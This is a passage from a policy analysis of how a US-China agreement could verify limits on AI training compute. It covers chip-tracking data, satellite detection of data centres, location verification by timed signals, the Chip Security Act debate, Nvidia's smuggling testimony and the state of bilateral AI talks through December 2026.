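*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding where chips are is harder than finding who owns them, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the chips.

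Satellites can help identify large sites. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside its relatively small building. A facility a tenth that size has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a boundary, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that active concealment could keep a site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret.

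A rough calculation shows what this means for a limit on training. An H100 can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would complete $10^{26}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 290 days. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that a site at the edge of what satellites can find could break a $10^{26}$ limit in less than a year. The same assumptions give these times for other limits:

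| Limit on operations | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| $10^{26}$ | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| $10^{25}$ | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| $10^{24}$ | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would prohibit training above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. Satellites might do much of the monitoring for a limit at the top of that range, but at the bottom, the chips that fit in one shipping container could exceed the limit within a year. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but makes secret violations much harder to find, and negotiators will face pressure to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

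The best remedy is probably to track new chips from the factory, as Shavit proposed. If every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. The small number of manufacturers makes this practical for now. Each country would still have to admit monitors to its chip factories, including the ones China is building to escape American controls. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two governments would check each other's tracking.

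### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most needed for a treaty were generally the least mature. Of the six at the core of the proposed treaty system, four still need research: meters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEGs and built-in off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, are at least partly usable now. These maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along.

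Even when the technology matures, inspectors might still need to visit. Ansari argues that a government with a specialized laboratory could alter a single chip but could not plausibly alter thousands. The sensible standard is therefore tamper-evident hardware, which still needs inspecting. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful and think a mature system with automatic rules might eventually let most AI chips go uninspected, though they expect some inspections to continue.

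Ansari expects the critical mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, based on CNAS's estimate of the development time plus four years for the new chips to spread. If work began in 2026, the mechanisms would be in place between about 2032 and 2034. In the more pessimistic of Ansari's two scenarios, chip manufacturing and training methods will have spread so widely by 2032 that governments can no longer insist on the mechanisms.

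## How governments and chipmakers responded, 2025 to December 2026

The first HEM to reach Congress was location verification, which confirms where a chip is. It is much simpler than a flexHEG and can run on security features that Nvidia's chips already have. Its sponsors wanted to catch smugglers and were not planning for a treaty, but the reactions to it are some of the best evidence of how Washington and Beijing would treat monitoring hardware that the other side controls.

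### The Chip Security Act and the H20

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Advanced AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as periodic check-ins with a server, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill did not cover chips that American companies install in the United States.

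On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. (A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.) The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but it published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

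Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, which would let someone disable the chips remotely, and that building in either is a bad idea. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia sees talk of backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because both could damage foreign customers' trust in the company.

Supporters answered that the bill requires neither. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The supporters are right about the text, but a Chinese buyer also has to consider what an American company could add later through a firmware update, and an American law offers little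 protection against that.

Transformer also reports the argument that mandatory tracking would drive foreign buyers to Huawei. By November 2026 China was ordering few Nvidia H200s, stronger chips that Washington lets it buy under license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, so tracking may have had little to do with it. Either way, features in American chips cannot help verify AI that runs on Chinese ones.

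### Locating a chip with timed signals

Most proposals for location verification use trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a signal, the chip signs its answer with a private key, and the landmark measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip that takes time $t$ puts the chip within a distance

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. In practice the chip is nearer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, cables do not run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer.

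That is good enough to catch some smuggling. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on the Chinese mainland, or even on the island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometers away. GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach inside a data center and are easy to fake. An owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so the method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. An owner who extracted the chip's key could also defeat the method by leaving another machine near the landmark to answer for a chip that had gone abroad.

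Cost estimates for location verification vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though even the upper figure is small compared with the price of the chips.

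A US-China agreement would be harder to verify, because the verifier would want to know whether a chip is in its declared building. A 1,500-kilometer radius around Beijing includes Shanghai. A one-millisecond response would shrink the radius to 150 kilometers, but only with a landmark near every declared data center, and each government would have to trust the landmarks on the other's territory.

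Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variant of location verification in which neighboring systems keep checking that they are still together, without establishing where they are. Anyone who wanted to move one system secretly would have to move the whole group. This might suit a government that wants to hide a site's address, although an inspector would first have to confirm what was in the group.

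CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University, is more cautious than the earlier proposals. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and finds timed signals and physical inspections the most feasible. Timed signals are more robust than inventory software, video inspections or mail-in inspections, and they cost less and scale better than physical inspections.

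CSET calls the cost of timed signals "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that location verification has significant shortcomings, which it thinks get too little attention. Its preferred system would use physical inspections to follow up leads. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken or unplugged, so someone has to go and look. Inspectors could still save many visits by using the signals to decide where to go first.

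CSET proposes that a trusted third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would certify this third party. That is reasonable for export control, but Beijing would see the third party as an American agent.

### The bill in 2026

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, instead of the original 180 days. The new text also defined a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include measures that are not on the chip, such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved location (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

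Auditor visits are therefore one way to comply with a chip security law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as useful flexibility for data centers with no outside connection, which cannot respond to a landmark's signal. Governments would presumably also be least willing to admit foreigners to those sites. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

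The bill had support from conservatives and AI safety groups. Dorsey (2026) called it a practical solution in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. Chipmakers opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

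Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said in November 2026 that the company's representatives had told him they could implement the measures. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, Foster supports the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible, because researchers had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s. In December 2025 Nvidia had also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

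Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate and to have that license checked before it could connect. This resembles the licensing schemes of 2024 and is hard to distinguish from the kill switch that supporters of the Chip Security Act had said nobody was asking for. If Foster introduces the bill, the Chinese regulator's suspicions of July 2025 will look better founded, regardless of what the H20 contained.

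By late 2026, chip smuggling had become a scandal. Reports suggested that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, had diverted some of them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony, presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but says no company can stop it alone.

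Nvidia had thus come to accept monitoring to combat smuggling, at least when it supplied the monitoring tool and its customers ran it. A rival government would want evidence that neither Nvidia nor its customers could alter.

By early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to pass the Chip Security Act. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill by October. In mid-November, the act was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's version, and observers expected the final text of the defense bill in December.

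On December 5, McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress would probably pass three measures by the end of the year to strengthen export controls. Two of them are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Both acts concern what China can buy or make, and would not help either country check how the other uses its chips.

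### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In Manhattan on September 20, 2026, during talks to prepare for that month's summit, Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That ruled out the trade Shavit had hoped for, in which the US would loosen the controls in return for verified limits on how chips are used.

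Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents along with the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The channel also relies on each government to report its own accidents, so neither side would learn from it about anything the other chose to hide.

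The Chinese side came closest to raising the problem of verification. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), a post by an account linked to Chinese state media, named three likely subjects: common risk grades, rules for reporting incidents, and wider international participation. It said the reporting rules should include deadlines and consequences for failing to report, but it did not suggest how anyone would discover that an incident had gone unreported.

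On November 10 Bessent described a similar agenda, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up the alert channel. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's statement, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

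Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Three days earlier, Washington had issued rules that extended chip licensing to several more countries and stopped Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they could not buy. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safeguards. Bessent described only one of them in any detail, an agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions.

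The dialogue may not have met in November. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the session as due that month, and no public report of it had emerged by early December. There is also no public sign that officials have discussed verification, let alone chips that could do it.

Researchers from the two countries have studied what their governments could verify together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, draws on lessons from past cooperation and argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross national borders. Its twelve authors include Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying from China and several Western specialists. The paper does not bind either government, but it shows that Chinese scholars are willing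 to publish on the subject under their own names.

### American chips that report to China

The Chip Security Act would require monitoring of chips abroad. A reciprocal agreement would also require chips in American data centers to produce evidence for Beijing, and neither government appears to have taken a public position on that requirement. Statements by officials, companies and analysts on related questions give some idea of how the argument would go.

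The case for accepting such chips is that China is unlikely to submit to monitoring otherwise. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* both argue, as do Baker and colleagues, that mutual checks could make restraint possible without trust. U.S. export controls cannot reach Huawei chips, so if Washington wants signed reports from clusters of them, it will have to offer something comparable.

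Among American officials, Bessent has come closest to this. After the Manhattan talks he said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. But he was describing an alert channel, which he presented as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. In November he also said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, as they needed to do. If the United States reported how much computing it was using, that would help Beijing measure the lead and perhaps judge how quickly it could grow.

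Congress is even less receptive. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by calling AI a race the United States must not lose. He asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). With a chair who questions Nvidia's loyalty, the committee is unlikely to support a chip that gives Beijing any oversight.

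Another objection, raised by Nvidia, is that hackers could exploit a control built into a chip. This objection applies equally to chips in the United States and China, and it is strongest against kill switches. A device that can only sign a short, agreed statement gives an attacker less to exploit, although a flaw in it might still expose model weights or military work on the same machine.

American objections would therefore closely resemble the ones China raised about the H20. In both cases, a government would have to trust that hardware a rival helped to specify did nothing beyond its stated purpose. Jointly made devices with open designs are meant to address both governments' concerns. Off-chip devices might be easier for Washington to accept, because American companies could unplug them if the agreement collapsed, whereas a feature built into the chip would remain in every machine that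 used it.
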